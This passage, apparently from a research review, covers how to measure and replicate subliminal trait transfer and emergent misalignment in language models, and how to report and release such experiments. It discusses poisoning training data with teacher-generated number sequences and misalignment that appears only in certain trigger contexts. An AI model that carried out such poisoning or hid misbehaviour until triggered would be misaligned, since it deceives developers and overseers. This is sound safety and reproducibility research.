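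Log-odds ratios mislead when the starting rate is tiny. In a test with 5,000 answers, a rise from 0.02% to 0.12% is a change from one answer to six, yet it has the same log-odds ratio as the large rise for cats. The size of the Trump effect is similarly uncertain on this scale. The control student's rate of 0.06% is three answers in 5,000. The log-odds ratio would have been 9.8 if it had given one such answer, 8.0 if it had given six, and infinite, without some correction, if it had given none.

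Percentage points mislead when the starting rate is very high or very low. A student that already names an animal 90% of the time can gain at most 10 points, so even a strong effect looks small. Percentage points also make large relative changes in rare behaviours look small, which matters if the trait is dangerous. A sixfold rise, from 0.02% to 0.12%, in how often a student complies with requests for help with an attack would deserve attention, provided that the test had enough answers to measure it.

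Some studies instead divide one effect by another. According to *Slow Decay and Silenced Expression* (2026), König and colleagues measure transmission as a normalised ratio. The results of Tang and colleagues on synthetic numbers also take this form. In one comparison, the probability of the target was 67.1% after training on real teacher data, 61.7% after training on synthetic data and 2.5% in the control. The synthetic data thus retained

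(61.7 − 2.5)/(67.1 − 2.5) = 92%

of the transfer, with an interval of 73% to 110%. Such ratios become unstable when the effect in the denominator is small. If real data had raised the rate by only 2 points, a change of 1 point in the synthetic result would have moved the ratio by 50 percentage points.

### When the score counts the wrong answers

Searching for the animal's name misses similar answers, such as "wolverine", which wolf students often give, and bees, which Nief and colleagues say their dragonfly students often liked. It can also count wrong answers, because "dragonfly" contains "dragon" and "beagle" contains "eagle". Dragon and dragonfly are both among the ten animals in the rerun by van der Weijden and colleagues, so a plain text search would count every dragonfly answer as a dragon answer. Matching whole words prevents these false matches but still misses answers like "wolverine".

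The wolverines may be part of a wider pattern. Zhao and Zhong (2026), in *Cross-Trait Transfer in Subliminal Learning*, tested whether a student also picks up traits related to its teacher's. They used 30 cities, 30 animals and 30 colours, and scored each student on all 30 members of its category. For a teacher with trait *z* and a possible answer *z′*, they calculated the average over ten questions of

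ln[p_after(z′)/p_before(z′)],

the gain in the log-probability of that answer. The experiments covered five models and several kinds of training data, which gave 900 combinations of teacher and condition.

In 678 of the 900 cases, another trait gained more than the teacher's own. In 508 of those, the other trait came from the same group, such as another city in the same region or a similar colour. For example, students of the teacher whose trait was emerald gained more for green than for emerald.

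The vermilion teacher shows how a replication could miss transfer. Compared with a control student, its student's log-probability was 10.89 higher for red and 6.21 higher for scarlet, but only 0.16 higher for vermilion. This made red more than 50,000 times as likely, but vermilion only about 17% more likely. A group that asked only about vermilion would have reported almost no transfer, even though the data had greatly changed the student's colour preferences.

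The answer that gains the most does not always become the most common, because the gain is relative to the starting probability. When the probabilities of the 30 colours are scaled to add up to 100%, the vermilion student assigns 83% to scarlet, 17% to red and 0.0014% to vermilion, even though red gained the most. The scaled figures also differ from how often each colour appears in ordinary answers. The untrained model gives lower-case "blue" a probability of 0.02%, which becomes 88% after scaling, and the scores do not count capitalised "Blue".

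The evidence that related traits rise together is fairly strong. Zhao and Zhong shuffled the group labels 100,000 times in each of their 30 conditions and found gains concentrated within groups in every condition, with a corrected p-value below 0.013. But they trained each student with only one seed, so the test does not show that a particular pair, such as vermilion and red, would behave the same way again. They also chose the colour groups for display and describe this analysis as exploratory.

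Invalid answers, which were common among the trait students in the Qwen rerun, create a further problem. A group can divide by all answers or by valid answers only, and the choice can reverse the result. Suppose that every answer naming the target is valid:

| | Valid answers | Target as share of all answers | Target as share of valid answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Control student | 99% | 15% | 15.2% |
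| Trait student | 50% | 10% | 20% |

The preference fell by 5 points as a share of all answers but rose by almost 5 as a share of valid answers. *Harmful Content Is Not Enough* keeps every answer in the total and counts those its filter removes as not misaligned, so the denominator is the same in each condition. This is a good choice for the main result because a group cannot improve it by discarding inconvenient answers. However, it can understate a preference when many answers are invalid, so the preference as a share of valid answers is a useful second measure. If the two measures disagree, the data do not support a claim about the direction of the effect.

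### The confusion-matrix test

Whether a result appears to replicate can also depend on the comparison. In *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace*, the untrained model gave no misaligned answers, while six models trained on insecure code gave them at rates of 1.75% to 5.25%. Emergent misalignment appears to replicate when these models are compared with the untrained model. But five models trained on an "educational" control set had rates of 4.5% to 8%, so these runs provide no evidence that insecure code causes more misalignment than the control data.

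Transfer experiments need to separate the teacher's trait from similar side effects of training. In one of the colour experiments by Zhao and Zhong, early in training, the log-probability of "blue" had fallen for 29 of 30 teachers, while the log-probabilities of most other colours had risen. A student from any of those teachers would have seemed to gain a preference for many colours.

The experimenter who worked with PolyPythias proposed a test that uses students of other traits as controls. The researchers train one student per trait and score every student on every trait, which produces a table called a confusion matrix. Let y_ij be the change in student *i*'s score on trait *j*, compared with the untrained model. The test fits

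y_ij = μ + s_i + t_j + γδ_ij + ε_ij.

Here μ is the overall mean, s_i is the student's general tendency to score high or low, t_j is the tendency of trait *j* to rise in all students, and ε_ij is noise. The term δ_ij is 1 when the student's teacher had trait *j* and 0 otherwise, so γ measures how much more students gain on their own teacher's trait than the other terms predict.

An invented example with three animals shows how this works. The figures are changes in percentage points:

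| Student's teacher | Cat | Owl | Wolf |
|---|---|---|---|
| Loves cats | **8** | 1 | 12 |
| Loves owls | 4 | **9** | 14 |
| Loves wolves | 0 | −1 | **16** |

Most of the wolf student's 16-point rise comes from ordinary drift under fine-tuning, even though it looks like the strongest case of transfer. The cat and owl students also name wolves more often, by 12 and 14 points. For a complete square table like this one, γ is the average of the diagonal minus the average of the other cells, which is 11 − 5 = 6.

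An ordinary control student can also reveal drift. The matrix also avoids mistaking disruption for the loss of a student's own trait, because giving fewer valid answers affects the student's whole row. A control student is still worth training, because γ cannot show whether all the students moved together in some other way.

The PolyPythias experiment applied the test to business, politics and entertainment, with one student for each. It found γ = 0.149 (standard error 0.045, 95% interval 0.061 to 0.238). The students gained about 0.15 more on their own teacher's topic than on the other topics, a difference that general drift in any one topic cannot explain.

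The standard error is probably too small for judging a replication, because the analysis treats individual evaluation results as independent observations when they come from only three students. A new data seed could change all of one student's results together, and the standard error doesn't include that variation. A stricter test would treat each student as one observation and calculate how often randomly assigning teachers to students gives a γ at least as large as the observed one. With three students, there are only six possible assignments, so the p-value cannot fall below 1/6. Using five students would give 120 assignments and lower the minimum p-value to about 0.008.

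Larger matrices take more computing time, since *n* traits require *n* students and *n*² evaluations. The experimenter suggests testing each student on only some of the traits, always including its own. Repeating a smaller matrix with new data seeds may be a better use of the same computing time, because it measures variation between seeds, which a single matrix does not.

The choice of traits also affects γ. If a matrix contains red, scarlet, crimson and vermilion, students may gain as much on each other's colours as on their own, and γ could be close to zero despite strong transfer. To test whether preferences transfer at all, a group should pick unrelated traits. Related traits are useful for testing how precisely a student copies its teacher.

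### Traits and questions chosen after the results

An original result probably overstates the true effect if the researchers tested many traits and reported the ones that worked best. Suppose a group tests ten animals, each with a true effect of 10 percentage points, and the estimates have a standard deviation of 10 points across data seeds. The highest of the ten estimates will be about 25 points on average. Repeating the experiment perfectly for that animal with new data would give about 10 points on average, so most of the effect would seem to have disappeared even though nothing about the animal or the method had changed.

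Selecting among animals can produce false positives, just as searching over adapter settings can. If ten animals are tested at the 5% level and none transfers, there is a 40% chance that at least one will appear to. Van der Weijden and colleagues follow Cloud and colleagues in not correcting for this. They warn readers not to treat a single animal's interval as an independent significance test, and instead ask whether transfer occurs broadly across traits, tasks and models. This is reasonable if the paper reports every trait it tested, but it does not help a replicator who picks the animal with the most impressive result from the figure.

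The original claim may also be narrower than readers assume. According to Nief and colleagues, Cloud and colleagues found transfer in Qwen only for cats, penguins, pandas and phoenixes. The famous owl result came from GPT-4.1 nano. Finding no owl preference after training Qwen with the original settings would therefore be consistent with the original study.

The choice of questions can affect the result as much as the choice of traits. Schreiber and Goldstein report that Betley and colleagues found a misalignment rate of 20% on eight questions they had selected after seeing the results, and 6% on 48 questions they had registered in advance. The eight questions were meant to show interesting behaviour. A high rate on them can be real, but it does not describe how the model behaves on questions in general.

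A replicator has to compare results from the same questions. Someone who used the 48 questions and found 6% would match the original result exactly, but if they compared it with the better-known 20%, which comes from different questions, the effect would seem 70% smaller.

Selecting questions is less of a problem if the group chooses them using one set of models and measures the effect on newly trained ones. The same applies to traits. A group can search freely for animals that transfer well, then generate new numbers for those animals and report only the new results as its estimate.

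### When a failed replication counts against the original claim

A null result should count against a transfer claim only if it passes five checks:

1. **The setup matches the claim.** The base model, type of teacher, data, prompts and training settings are the original ones, and the untrained model names the target about as often as it did in the original study.
2. **The procedure can detect transfer.** The teacher shows the trait, and a positive control succeeds.
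3. **The scoring matches.** The group uses the original questions and matching rule, and the result stays the same whether invalid answers are included or not.
4. **No related trait has risen instead.** Students of a wolf-loving teacher, for example, have not started to prefer wolverines.
5. **The interval is narrow enough.** It includes variation between data seeds and excludes an effect of the size claimed.

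If the first or second check fails, the null result provides almost no evidence about the claim. The type of teacher is easy to overlook. *Slow Decay and Silenced Expression* cites work in which students expressed a trait less strongly when their teachers had been fine-tuned instead of prompted, so changing only the type of teacher could make an effect too small to detect.

For misalignment, the first check should include prompts that resemble the training data. *Conditional misalignment* (2026) argues that common interventions can hide emergent misalignment until a particular context triggers it. For instance, its experiments put ordinary questions inside a web application template or add a note that the user is a Python programmer. A student that passes the standard questions may still behave badly in such contexts, so a null result on the standard questions applies only to those questions.

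If a replication fails the third check, the direction of the effect is unknown. If it fails only the fourth, the student has learned something from the teacher, but the original description of what it learned may be too specific. A group that finds a preference for wolverines instead of wolves has evidence for transfer, but also evidence against the claim that students copy the exact preference.

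Most small replications will fail the fifth check. Suppose the original study reported a 15-point effect, and results vary between data sets with a standard deviation of 15 points. Even if the effect is real, about one data set in six will show no increase. With six data sets, the 95% margin is about ±16 points, so a measured average of 2 points is compatible with the original 15. Halving the margin would take about 18 data sets. The group should also allow for selection in the original study. If it reported the best of ten animals, the true effect may be well below 15 points, and the group needs to exclude that smaller value too.

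A null result that passes all five checks is good evidence against the claim for that trait, model and procedure. Replications would have to fail across many traits, including those that have transferred most reliably, to provide evidence against the broader claim that preferences can pass through number sequences. For a claim about Qwen, cats and pandas would be a better starting point than owls.

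## Reporting rules and a complete record for a transfer experiment

A replicator can match the original prompts and settings only if the original authors wrote them down. Conferences and research communities already have rules on what authors must report. Following these rules would prevent some of the omissions described so far, such as an unnamed model version, but most of the rules assume a study with one model and one prompt. A transfer experiment has a teacher, a student and usually a control, each with its own prompts and settings.

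### What existing rules require

NeurIPS, one of the largest machine-learning conferences, rejects papers without review if they lack its checklist. *LLM Layers Immediately Correct Each Other* (2026) reprints the instructions, which require authors to answer each question with yes, no or "NA" and justify the answer in a sentence or two. Reviewers consider the answers, and the final checklist appears with the published paper.

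NeurIPS requires a reasonable route to reproducing the results, but it does not require code. In its 2021 checklist and the successor, NeurIPS (2022), it told authors to give the exact command and environment but only encouraged them to release code. In 2021, "no because the code is proprietary" was an acceptable answer. Similarly, under the separate NeurIPS code policy, submitted code should ideally run as it stands, and authors must explain why if it cannot. An experiment on GPT-4.1 nano could therefore comply fully, even though OpenAI has since withdrawn the model.

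IJCAI, another large AI conference, uses a criterion that suits withdrawn models better. Its reviewers judge whether an expert with access to any missing code or data could confidently reproduce the main results from the paper's description. IJCAI does not expect authors to submit the accompanying checklist, though.

The most relevant rules come from software engineering. *Guidelines for Empirical Studies in Software Engineering involving Large Language Models* (Baltes, Angermeir and colleagues, 2025) requires the exact model version, the configured parameters and the date of the experiment. The date matters because a commercial model can change while its version name stays the same. For fine-tuned models, it also requires the method, data and hyperparameters. It recommends an open model as a baseline, which Cloud and colleagues' Qwen experiment provided for their GPT-4.1 nano results.

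A guideline for social scientists, *Replicability, Reproducibility, and Robustness in Political and Social Science Research* (2026), adds that replicators should set a margin for success in advance, such as two standard deviations either side of the original mean. Setting a margin in advance is sensible, but this one can be far too wide for transfer experiments. If the original effect was 15 percentage points and results vary between data sets with a standard deviation of 15 points, the margin runs from −15 to 45. A replication in which the student had learned nothing would then count as successful. A useful margin has to exclude zero, which usually means averaging over more data sets.

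### How often authors comply

Surveys show that published papers often leave out basic details. *Reflections on the Reproducibility of Commercial LLM Performance in Empirical Software Engineering* (Angermeir et al., 2025) examined 85 articles and found that 8 did not identify the model beyond terms such as "ChatGPT". *Reporting LLM Prompting in Automated Software Engineering* (Korn et al., 2026) found that more than 80% of the conference reviewers surveyed considered the exact model version essential, but few of the papers examined gave it.

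| Detail | Papers that report it | Survey |
|---|---|---|
| Prompts or prompt templates | 50 of 85 (59%) | Angermeir and colleagues |
| Temperature | 29 of 85 (34%) | Angermeir and colleagues |
| Other sampling settings | 14 of 85 (16%) | Angermeir and colleagues |
| Exact model version | 16.4% | Korn and colleagues |

Released files do not always make up for these omissions. Angermeir and colleagues found only five of the studies they considered fit for reproduction. They partly reproduced two and failed to reproduce the other three. The obstacles included missing scripts, imports of modules that did not exist and outdated interfaces to hosted models.

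Other surveys also found incomplete reporting. *LLM-Assisted Empirical Software Engineering* (2026) covers 69 research tasks and found that authors report prompts fairly often but report settings and validation procedures inconsistently. According to *Computer Science Conferences Should Require Nonrepudiable Experimental Results* (2026), Gundersen and Kjensmo surveyed 400 papers from two AI conferences and found that none documented everything needed for a reproduction, with a typical paper documenting 20% to 30%.

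These rates do not apply directly to transfer papers, because most of the software-engineering studies use an existing model instead of training one, and authors who study the effects of fine-tuning may describe it more carefully. The surveys do show that professional agreement on which details are essential has not been enough to get those details reported.

### What the rules miss

A transfer experiment needs at least four prompt records, one each for the teacher, the control model, student training and evaluation. Printing only the owl prompt would satisfy a rule to report "the prompt", but it would leave out the others. In the system-prompt experiments, changing only the evaluation prompt cut the cat rate from 39.0% to 2.6%. Baltes and colleagues cite a finding from outside this field that prompt formatting can shift a model's accuracy by up to 76 percentage points.

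The rules also make it easy to overlook the teacher. If the teacher and student are both fine-tuned models, each has its own training data and hyperparameters, but an author can answer a question about "the fine-tuning" by describing only the student's. Of the seven study types in the software-engineering guidelines, the closest covers models that produce synthetic data for training other models. Such data are usually a means to an end, but a transfer experiment studies what they carry from the teacher, so readers also need evidence that the teacher had the trait.

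Papers need to describe their controls in more detail than a general request for baselines would produce. A paper may satisfy such a request with one unexplained baseline percentage and still not show how large the effect was.

### Reproducibility statements in practice

In *Evaluation and Restoration of Safety in Reasoning-Tuned LLMs*, Latif, Dailey and colleagues (2026) are unusually open about the gaps in their record. They trained VibeThinker-3B, a small reasoning model, to give fewer harmful answers. Although this was not a transfer experiment, the same gaps could easily occur in one.

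The group lists the versions of 12 software packages but recorded no permanent revision identifier for the model. It used whichever copy was in its local cache, so anyone without that cache can't be sure of starting from the same weights. The group also did not release the trained weights.

The released code also differs from the code that ran. The training method repeatedly tests 30 slightly altered copies of the model and moves the weights towards the better ones. An "anchor" term pulls the weights back towards their starting values. The version with the anchor reduced unsafe responses from 15.4% to 9.9%, while the version without it reduced them only to 13.8%. But the released worker program is an older copy that lacks the anchor functions, and it accepts four inputs where the main program sends six. Outsiders can rewrite the anchor from its equation but cannot inspect the code behind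 the paper's main comparison.

Latif and colleagues also disclose that they used one training seed for each method and had tested earlier models on the same 200 test prompts. Their confidence intervals therefore describe particular trained models, not how reliably the methods work. A replicator can use these disclosures to decide what to test next, although they do not make the evidence stronger.

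The paper is less clear about which responses it released. The ethics statement warns that the files contain raw answers to harmful requests, but the reproducibility statement says that the 6,400 records behind the main table contain only labels, so nobody can judge the same responses again. These statements can both be true if the raw answers come from other runs, but a list of what each file contains would have made this clear.

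In *THINKSAFE*, Lee, Park and colleagues (2026) have a frozen copy of the student write the training data under an added instruction to refuse harmful prompts. This resembles an experiment with a prompted teacher, but here the trait is visible in the data. They quote an example of the instruction, name the safety model that filters the answers, and report the adapter's rank (32), α (16), dropout (0.05) and target matrices. They also released their code, models and data sets. The rank and α give a multiplier of 0.5 with standard scaling but about 2.8 with rank-stabilised scaling, so even this description benefits from a configuration file.

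Testing many configurations can partly compensate for using few seeds. Yang, Padarha and colleagues (2025) found in *Agentic Reinforcement Learning for Search Misaligns Instruction-Tuning* that training models to use a search tool made them more willing to run harmful searches. The effect appeared in two model families, at four sizes and with two training algorithms. If eight independently trained configurations all moved in the same direction, a two-sided sign test would give a p-value of 2/256, or about 0.008. That would be good evidence of a general effect, but it would not show how much the results for any one configuration vary between seeds.

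Yang and colleagues used greedy decoding, which always picks the most probable token, to make the responses deterministic. But when Latif and colleagues evaluated the same checkpoints twice with greedy decoding and matching recorded settings, the ranking of the methods changed. One method went from 3.0 points worse than the untrained model to 5.5 points better. Authors should therefore save the answers even when they expect to be able to regenerate them.

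### The minimum record, filled in for a wolf experiment

The tables below give a complete record for a transfer experiment, using one result from Nief and colleagues as an example. Nief and colleagues trained a Qwen student with a rank-8 adapter on numbers from a wolf-loving teacher. The student named wolves in 20.8% of its answers under Qwen's default system prompt.

An entry belongs in the minimum record if changing it can create or remove transfer, or if nobody could rebuild the experiment or interpret its result without it. Most of the evidence for these choices comes from the experiments in earlier sections on system prompts, adapter settings and fine-tuned teachers.

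| Stage | What to record | Wolf experiment |
|---|---|---|
| Base model | Checkpoint and revision for teacher and student | Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct for both; revision **missing** |
| Base model | Chat template and its default prompt | Default prompt printed; template revision **missing** |
| Teacher | Full prompt, steering vector or training recipe | System prompt; wording printed for cats, not wolves |
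| Teacher | Evidence that it shows the trait | **Missing** |
| Generation | Requests and system prompts | One example request; the full set is **missing** |
| Generation | Temperature and other sampling rules | **Missing** for the main runs |
| Filter | Rules, and the prompt of any judge | Only correctly formatted three-digit numbers; no judge |
| Filter | Number of examples kept | 10,000 |
| Student training | System prompt | Qwen default |
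| Student training | Rank, α, multiplier and adapted matrices | 8, 8 and 1; attention and feedforward matrices |
| Student training | Optimiser, learning rate and schedule | AdamW, 0.0002, linear with 5 warm-up steps |
| Student training | Passes, batch size and updates | 3 passes; batches of 66; about 455 updates, by calculation |
| Evaluation | System prompt | Qwen default |
| Evaluation | Questions and answers per question | 50 questions, 100 answers each; full list **missing** |
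| Evaluation | Temperature and other sampling rules | **Missing** |
| Evaluation | Scoring rule | The answer contains the target word |
| Controls | Untrained model under the same prompt | 8.9%; evaluation prompt **missing** |
| Controls | Control student | **Missing** |
| Seeds | Number of data and training seeds, with the spread | Six data seeds by default; spread shown only in a figure |
| Released files | Code and filtered training data | **Missing** |

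A record for a fine-tuned teacher needs a second set of training entries, covering the teacher's data, adapter, optimiser and number of updates.

By the standards of the surveys, this is a good record. Nief and colleagues name the exact model, state the prompts for student training and evaluation separately, and print the formula for the adapter's scale. But one gap, a missing label on the baseline, leaves the size of the effect uncertain by half or more. The wolf rate is about 12 points above the published baseline of 8.9%, but 18 to 20 points above the rate for students trained under other prompts, who named wolves in only 0.3% to 2.6% of answers when tested under the Qwen default.

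Each missing setting also multiplies the number of versions a replicator might have to run. If the generation temperature, the evaluation temperature and the template revision each have two plausible values, there are eight possible experiments. Running all eight and reporting only the result closest to 20.8% would make the replication look better than it was.

The minimum record includes the filtered training data because the data seed explains most of the variation in these experiments. With the original 10,000 examples, a replicator can check student training separately from data generation.

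### Desirable additions

The next group of entries helps a replicator find the cause of a failure or answer questions the original paper did not ask. Some, such as adapter dropout, may prove essential.

| Stage | What to record | Wolf experiment |
|---|---|---|
| Base model | Checksums of the weights and tokenizer | **Missing** |
| Generation | All completions, including rejected ones | **Missing** |
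| Student training | Number format | bf16, or fp16 as a fallback; which one ran is **missing** |
| Student training | Dropout and weight decay | **Missing** |
| Evaluation | Raw answers and the share of invalid ones | **Missing** |
| Controls | A trait known to transfer in the same setup | Cats, at 39.0% |
| Seeds | The actual seed values | **Missing** |
| Search | Every setting tried, including failures | Ten ranks and full fine-tuning reported |
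| Software | Programs and their versions | vLLM and PEFT named; versions **missing** |
| Hardware | Graphics card and running time | One A100, H100 or H200; just under an hour on average |
| Released files | Adapters of the student and control student | **Missing** |

Most of these entries can go in a file instead of the paper. The programs that run the experiment can write this file, which is more reliable than copying settings by hand afterwards. The programs can also save the code version's identifier and exit at startup if the code has uncommitted changes. That would have prevented the mismatch between the released and executed code in the work of Latif and colleagues.

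### The cost of a fuller record

The case for shorter reports comes from research on human-computer interaction. According to Baltes and colleagues, Navarro and colleagues want reporting rules to allow for authors' time, costs and page limits, and want authors to disclose prompts according to how central the prompts are to a paper's claims. Baltes and colleagues favour fuller disclosure, with exceptions for privacy and confidentiality, and allow authors to put much of the detail in supplementary files.

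For transfer experiments, the argument for fuller disclosure is stronger than the argument against it, because authors can't reliably tell in advance which prompts are central. The Qwen default looked like an irrelevant formatting detail until Nief and colleagues changed it. Page limits are a weak objection when the record can go in a supplementary file.

Extra training runs are a more serious burden, but controls need little compute compared with a large study. Nief and colleagues ran about 10,000 experiments and estimate that they used 12,000 GPU-hours. Control students at ten adapter ranks, with six data seeds each, would have taken about 60 GPU-hours, or 0.5% of the total, and the same controls would have served every animal under that training prompt. For a small group that trains only six students, six controls would roughly double the compute, but the group could test fewer ranks and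 keep the controls.

Saving a model revision during the experiment takes one line of code, but recovering an unsaved one later may be impossible, as Latif and colleagues found.

### Checklists without checks

Another objection is that authors can fill in a checklist without doing what it describes. *Computer Science Conferences Should Require Nonrepudiable Experimental Results* makes this argument most strongly, saying that checklists verify "intention, not execution". Someone who invented their results could complete any such checklist.

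Carelessness is better documented than fraud. Jinnath and Zhao (2026), in *Is the ACL Responsible NLP Checklist a Box-Ticking Exercise?*, analysed 73,922 checklist answers from 3,214 papers at EMNLP 2025, a natural language processing conference. Authors who answered "no" had to explain why, but 44.9% of their explanations were poor, often just a few words or nothing. In 6% of the checklists, the answer to a main question contradicted an answer to one of its sub-questions. Jinnath and Zhao also report that an earlier study of 10,405 submissions, by Magnusson and colleagues, found that some authors gave the same answer to every question. Papers with more "yes" answers had higher acceptance rates. This may be because better papers have more "yes" answers, but it also gives authors a reason to answer "yes".

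Jinnath and Zhao recommend a minimum word count for explanations. This would stop authors from leaving them empty, but a long explanation can still be wrong. The record above is harder to fill in carelessly because its entries are values and files, not yes-or-no answers. A reader can download the stated model revision or count the training examples. Invented data would pass these checks, so independent reruns are still necessary.

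AI agents can now do some of this checking. *Author-in-the-loop Agentic Reproducibility Auditing for a Machine Learning Conference* (2026) describes a system in which authors submit code and data with a table that has one row for each figure or table in the main text, and state whether each result is fully, partly or not reproducible. An agent then follows their instructions, runs what it can within a fixed budget and drafts questions about any problems. After approval, the questions appear on GitHub for the authors to answer. In one example, the agent ran a script successfully but found that its output did not match the paper, which a checklist alone would not have revealed.

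A similar template on Overleaf, an online editor for scientific papers, has a field for the exact version of the code. The field is optional, even though an auditor who runs a different version may get different results.

These audits test whether code, data and instructions work together. They do not show whether the written description is sufficient, because the agent has the code. To test the description, researchers could give an agent only the paper, ask it to rebuild the experiment and list every value it had to guess, then compare its choices with the original code. The list of guesses would matter more than the final wolf rate, since an agent might reproduce that rate by happening to choose the right temperature. This test would suit transfer experiments because a run on a 7-billion-parameter model takes about an hour.

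Human researchers also have a new incentive to replicate experiments. NeurIPS's *MLRC 2026* (2026) announced that the conference would add an official track for reproducibility papers accepted by the journal *Transactions on Machine Learning Research*. If more researchers expect to publish reruns, authors have more reason to expect someone to use their records.

### Releasing misaligned teachers and their data

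The strongest reason to withhold part of a record is that some files could help people cause harm. Nief and colleagues raise this concern about their own work, noting that attackers could use subliminal learning to poison training data and that knowing which adapter settings work could help them. They also argue that the same knowledge helps defenders.

Under the NeurIPS Code of Ethics, authors should release any model with a high risk of misuse only with safeguards, such as requiring users to accept a code of conduct before they get access. This supports controlled release but does not generally excuse withholding everything. According to the NeurIPS handbook, the code also informs the conference's submission checklist.

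The right level of access depends on the trait. A student that likes wolves poses almost no risk, so researchers have little reason to withhold the data or adapters. A broadly misaligned teacher is riskier, because someone could use it directly or have it write training data that looks harmless. Someone could also mix number sequences from such a teacher into another developer's training set, although the sequences would probably have little effect on a different base model. Researchers who publish these sequences should clearly state the trait and the base model so that developers can exclude the files.

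Withholding only the adapter protects very little if the complete recipe is public, because anyone with similar data and settings could train a new teacher with little compute. Schreiber and Goldstein needed only 43 updates to train each of their adapters on insecure code, and training on bad medical advice made all 12 of their open models misaligned. Authors who consider the adapter too dangerous to publish also need to consider restricting the harmful training data.

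A partial release can still support much of the checking. For a misaligned teacher, the public part could contain:

- the full record, the code and the evaluation questions;
- the teacher's misalignment rates and the judge's score for every answer;
- the control teacher's adapter and data, if tests show that the control is not misaligned;
- a checksum for each restricted file.

Approved researchers would receive the adapter, the harmful training examples and the raw answers. The checksums would let them confirm that they had the original files.

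With only the scores, outsiders can recalculate a published rate but cannot test whether another judge would have scored the answers differently, as in the label records of Latif and colleagues. When a misalignment result is disputed, at least one independent group needs access to the answers.

Access on request also depends on someone handling the requests. Researchers should name the institution that holds the files, the conditions for access and how long the files will remain available. An offer to share files by email may fail when a student graduates or a company closes a project.
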